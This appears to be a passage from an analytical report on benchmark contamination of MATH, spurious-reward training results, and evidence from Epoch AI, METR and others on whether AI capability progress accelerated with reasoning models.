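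The dispute matters less for MATH because the usual score counts one attempt per problem. If a model becomes more reliable, its higher score is valid even if it learned no new mathematics. The result would matter more for problems that a base model can't solve in any number of attempts.

### Memorised problems

Some models have memorized parts of MATH. Wu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of the text of each MATH-500 problem and asked it to continue. According to Gupta and Joshi, the model reproduced the missing text for 54.6% of the problems, while Llama-3.1-8B did so for 3.8%.

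This helps to explain a strange result in *Spurious Rewards* (2025), for which Shao and colleagues trained the same Qwen model with random rewards, regardless of whether its answers were correct. Gupta and Joshi report that its MATH-500 score still rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards were correct. Llama and OLMo 2, two other families of open models, gained little or got worse. Qwen's gains also largely disappeared on the 2025 AIME, which is newer than the model.

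Wu and colleagues attribute the gains to contamination. When they repeated the experiment on their new arithmetic problems, only correct rewards gave steady improvement. Random rewards made training unstable, and rewarding wrong answers made performance collapse. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that training with meaningless rewards pushes the model to retrieve stored answers instead of working them out.

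Shao and colleagues argue instead that the training method's limits on each update strengthen habits the model already has, and that this model has a useful habit of reasoning in code. Part of the gain may simply reflect a poor choice of prompt. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that Qwen's mathematics models are very sensitive to prompt format, so a badly chosen prompt can make the score before training too low.

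Memorisation is probably not the full explanation, because random rewards can help other models too. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an OLMo 2 model with random rewards on strings of random tokens. The results differed sharply depending on whether the strings came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. Neither the strings nor the rewards contained any mathematics to learn, so the instruction must have brought out behaviour that the model already had. Gupta and Joshi regard the question as open, but they draw the practical lesson that almost any reward can look useful on a benchmark older than the model.

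Another test for memorisation, *MATH-Perturb* (2025) by Huang and colleagues, alters level-5 problems in two ways. The original method still works after a simple alteration but fails after a hard one, even though the wording changes only slightly. In an invented example, the problem is to find the least value of x² − 6x + 13. Completing the square gives (x − 3)² + 4, so the answer is 4. Changing 13 to 14 is a simple alteration, and the same method gives 5. Requiring x to be at least 5 is a hard alteration, because the answer becomes 8 but a model that repeats the familiar method will still give 4.

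Huang and colleagues expect hard alterations to become a main weak point for models as ordinary scores rise. Lower scores on these alterations don't prove memorisation. *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) points out that the alterations also make the problems more complex, so even a model that had never seen the originals could find them harder.

None of these results applies directly to o1. The random-reward and truncated-problem results are mainly about one small Qwen model, and Llama behaved differently. OpenAI hasn't released o1's training data, so outsiders can't search it for MATH problems. DeepSeek searched its own data and removed about six million texts that shared a run of ten words or symbols with test questions or solutions. It warned that this filter would miss reworded problems and that tests published before 2024 might still be contaminated.

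Newer problems give a better check on memorisation. DeepSeek-V3's training data ends in July 2024, before the CNMO 2024 olympiad. R1-Zero, which was built on the same base model, scored 88.1% there against V3's 43.2%, and memorised answers are very unlikely to explain the gap. DeepSeek's table also lists o1-mini at 67.6% and GPT-4o at 10.8%. The reasoning models' advantage is therefore much larger on these problems than on MATH, whereas memorisation would tend to produce the reverse. Memorisation could still have added a few points on MATH, which would matter for a score of 90.2% but much less for one in the mid-nineties.

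## Studies of whether progress sped up

GPT-4o scored 76.6% on MATH in May 2024, o1 scored 94.8% in September, and o3-high scored 98.1% the following April. The score rose by 18.2 points in the first four months and by 3.3 points in the next seven. o1 missed only 5.2% of the problems, so no later model could gain more than 5.2 points over it. When scores are this close to 100%, they are a poor measure of how fast models are improving.

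The slowdown is milder when measured by the proportional drop in errors. The share of wrong answers fell from 23.4% to 5.2% in four months, then to 1.9% over the next seven. Monthly gains in points fell almost tenfold, but the time needed to halve the errors rose only from just under two months to nearly five.

Even the error counts are uncertain. GPT-4o's score is for the full test, while the scores for o1 and o3-high are for MATH-500. Using the 96.4% that OpenAI's later table gives for o1, errors fell 6.5-fold from GPT-4o to o1, but only 1.9-fold from o1 to o3-high. o3-high missed only nine or ten of the 500 problems, so a few mistakes in the answer key could noticeably change the result. To find out whether progress sped up, researchers also need harder tests.

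### One scale for many tests

The main study of the question is Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April. It tracks four measures of ability:

| Measure | What it covers | Did it speed up? |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) | Many benchmarks combined | Yes |
| METR time horizon | Length of the tasks, mostly in software, that a model can do | Yes |
| Maths index | MATH Level 5 and harder mathematics tests | Yes |
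| WeirdML index | Machine-learning problems, with five tries at working code | No |

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures a task's length by how long a human expert needs to complete it. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The maths index combines results from MATH Level 5, an imitation of the AIME, MathArena, and FrontierMath, which is a much harder test.

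To put these tests on one scale, Epoch AI used an item-response model, a method from educational testing. It gives each model an ability θ, and each question a difficulty b and a "discrimination" a, which is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The chance of a correct answer is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

Suppose a question has a = 1 and b = 0. A model with ability 0 has a 50% chance of solving it. Raising the ability one unit at a time lifts the chance to 73%, 88%, 95% and 98%, so the gain per unit shrinks from 23 percentage points to 3. On a harder question with b = 4, the last step, from ability 3 to 4, lifts the chance from 27% to 50%. FrontierMath, which has harder questions, can therefore measure progress that MATH no longer can, and results from models that have taken both tests can be used to place the two on one scale.

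### Eight curves

Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. The slowest-growing was a single straight line, and the fastest was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. Another used separate straight lines for reasoning models and ordinary models.

A flexible curve can fit past data well without capturing the underlying trend, so Epoch AI judged the curves by how well they predicted later data. It fitted each curve to the data up to some date, measured its prediction error over the next six months, then added another data point and repeated the process.

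On the three measures that sped up, the two separate lines predicted best overall. Reasoning models showed a one-off jump, then improved two to three times as fast. The conclusion held whether Epoch AI used only record-setting models or all the main numbered releases from the big developers. But several steadily accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so the results don't show whether the pace changed once or keeps increasing.

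On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted scores best. Epoch AI suggests this is because recent training has not focused on tasks like WeirdML's, which allow few tries and no outside tools. It also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, which makes a change of slope hard to detect. The result is therefore weak evidence against a general speed-up.

In an update with data to September 2026, Epoch AI found that the best reasoning models gained 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), compared with 6 for the best non-reasoning models. When OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, the trend line for reasoning models was already 4.7 points above the line for non-reasoning models, equal to about nine months of progress at the slower rate.

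Epoch AI counts every model after GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, as a reasoning model, so the trend lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models overlap for less than six months. The comparison is therefore mostly between earlier and later models, and anything else that sped up AI after 2024 would also make the reasoning line steeper. Epoch AI acknowledges that more test-time compute, heavier reinforcement learning and written-out reasoning all arrived within a few months of each other.

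METR's own figures also show a speed-up, though its size depends on the tasks. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the time horizon has doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023, and every 89 days since 2024. With METR's older set of tasks, it doubled every 165 days since 2023 and every 109 days since 2024. Human times for the longest tasks are also uncertain, because METR had measured them for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more and estimated the rest.

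### When the break came

An earlier analysis by Epoch AI seems to rule out o1 as the cause of the speed-up. Epoch AI fitted two straight lines that meet at a break to ECI data up to December 2025. The best date for the break was 8 April 2024, five months before o1-preview, and the slope rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. The 90% interval for the date runs from March 2023 to August 2024, so it ends before OpenAI released any reasoning model.

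However, the method could easily have made the break look too early. It requires the two lines to meet, so it cannot show a sudden jump, and a jump in September would make the estimated break earlier. The later ECI lines suggest roughly how much earlier, because the line for reasoning models, extended backwards, meets the line for ordinary models in early February 2024, seven months before o1-preview came out.

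The earlier analysis probably also dated the September 2024 version of Gemini 1.5 Pro to May. Its data list the model once, in May, with a score of 132.3, while the later data give 127.2 for the May version and 132.7 for the September one. Epoch AI put the break in METR's time horizons in October 2024, just after the release of o1-preview.

Some of the speed-up may have begun without long chains of thought. In METR's original estimates, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a time horizon of about 30 minutes, compared with 22 minutes for o1-preview. A contributor to the online discussion *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* suggests that Anthropic had already used a form of reinforcement learning on checkable answers that did not produce long reasoning. This is speculation, though it would fit the break in April.

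In a November 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist observes that only OpenAI's ECI progress sped up in 2024. Anthropic's slope also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025. nostalgebraist suspects this is because Anthropic started large-scale reasoning training later. Another possible explanation is that Anthropic's AI systems are now speeding up its research, as Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*.

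Models have improved much more slowly at tasks they must do without writing out their reasoning. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5.5 has a time horizon of about three minutes under this restriction, and that the horizon has doubled about once a year since 2019. The tasks differ from METR's, so the rates are not directly comparable, but the gap suggests that much of the recent speed-up depends on written reasoning.

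### Compute-equivalent gain

Compute-equivalent gain measures how much more pretraining compute would be needed to match the improvement from a new method. If a method raises a score as much as a tenfold increase in compute would, its gain is tenfold.

In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated how large an increase in compute would match the effect of reasoning training. It fitted an S-shaped curve to the compute and scores of OpenAI's GPT models, used the curve to estimate how much compute an ordinary model would need to match o1, and divided that by GPT-4o's compute. On GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, the ratio was about 9. Across three tests, including MATH Level 5, and several pairs of models, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100, with a central value of around 10.

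Epoch AI then used two Claude models to separate the effect of reasoning training from that of longer thinking. It assumed that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added, and compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gains with thinking on and off. The two causes contributed about equally. Because these gains multiply, an even split of a tenfold gain would be about 3.2-fold from each.

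Epoch AI called parts of its own method "quite suspicious". The result depends on how long the model reasons, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet generated 10 to 20 times as much text with thinking on. That model may also have had other improvements. There were few data points, some of them possibly contaminated, and nobody outside OpenAI knows which ordinary model o3 was built on. The calculation also ignores improvements in pretraining methods, which could make the estimate for reasoning too low.

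A simpler calculation gives a similar answer. Epoch AI found that scores on MATH Level 5 rise by about 17 points for every tenfold increase in pretraining compute. o1-preview beat GPT-4o by 20 points, 68% to 48%, which is equivalent to increasing pretraining compute by a factor of 10^(20/17), or about 15. o1-mini's 33-point lead is equivalent to a factor of about 87.

But the same calculation equates the rise of Gemini 1.5 Pro, a non-reasoning model, from 36% to 67% between February and September 2024 with about a 67-fold increase in compute. Google almost certainly did not use 67 times as much compute for the September version, so other changes must have produced most of that gain. The trend used in the calculation is noisy, and none of these figures is precise. Even so, Google's improvements to a non-reasoning model within 2024 produced a larger compute-equivalent gain on this test than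 the step from GPT-4o to o1-preview, so a large gain of this kind doesn't show that reasoning training was the cause.

OpenAI's records offer better evidence on the cause. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published the company's figures for pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before later training. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) points out that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. On the ECI they score 129 and 147, a gap that would have taken about three years at the old rate, but OpenAI released them 11 months apart. Nearly all of that improvement must have come after pretraining, though the figures don't show how much came from reinforcement learning and how much from longer thinking.

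### Mathematics, code and everything else

The measures on which progress sped up focus heavily on mathematics and programming, the subjects best suited to reinforcement learning on checkable answers. Epoch AI warns that progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

Reasoning improves scores on most benchmarks. In its August 2025 analysis, Epoch AI found essentially no improvement on about 10% of them and gains of more than five points on most of the rest. Reasoning made essentially no difference on GeoBench, which tests whether a model can identify where a photograph was taken, and helped little on a creative-writing test. But benchmarks tend to have answers that are easy to check, so this sample probably overstates how much reasoning helps in general.

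Work that calls for judgment is harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff found none of the designs useful. This result shows a weakness in current models, but not how fast they are improving. The difficulty of measuring such work matters much less for mathematics, because the maths index sped up along with the broader measures.

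### A temporary speed-up?

The speed-up could also be real but short-lived. When reasoning models first appeared, developers were spending very little on reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models* estimates that this stage cost about $1 million for DeepSeek-R1, while leading companies often spent tens of millions on pretraining a model. A company that starts with so little spending can multiply it several times before the cost becomes a problem, but it can do this only once.

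In May 2025, Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* used this argument to warn of a possible slowdown, perhaps within a year. OpenAI's o3 came out four months after o1 and had ten times as much reasoning training, while total training compute was growing only about fourfold a year. DeepSeek-R1's reinforcement learning took about 6 × 10²³ operations, and the largest training runs of the time took more than 10²⁶, at least 170 times as many. If reasoning training kept growing tenfold every four months, it would close that gap in about nine months and could then grow only as fast as total training compute.

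Epoch AI hedged the forecast in both directions, since suitable training problems might run out sooner, or better data and methods might keep progress fast after compute growth slowed. Others have since made the same argument. Popst, a commenter on the Alignment Forum, notes that developers were scaling expensive methods "from very low baselines". A comment on *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* suggests that the whole effect might move the long-term trend forward by less than a year.

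The slowdown had not appeared a year later. In August 2025, Greenblatt (2025) judged in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that progress on METR's tasks was about 50% faster than its historical rate, though without very large jumps. The following January, Epoch AI (2026) described capabilities as "accelerating". GPT-5.5 Pro, released in April 2026, scored 161.7 on the ECI, slightly above the straight-line trend for reasoning models.

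Time horizons grew faster than some forecasters expected. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) revisits Cotra's January prediction that the best model would reach a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of 2026. By early March, METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, up from about 5 for a model released two and a half months earlier. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. In May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

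Progress from reasoning training could still have slowed without showing up in these measures, if gains from another source made up the difference. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. gw (2026) suggests in *gw's Shortform* the ordinary explanation that two years of delayed pretraining improvements arrived together. The ECI combines gains from every source, so its steady slope does not show that reasoning training kept up its early pace.

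AI systems have moved far beyond school competition problems and now solve famous open problems in mathematics. In 2026, an OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a million-dollar prize.
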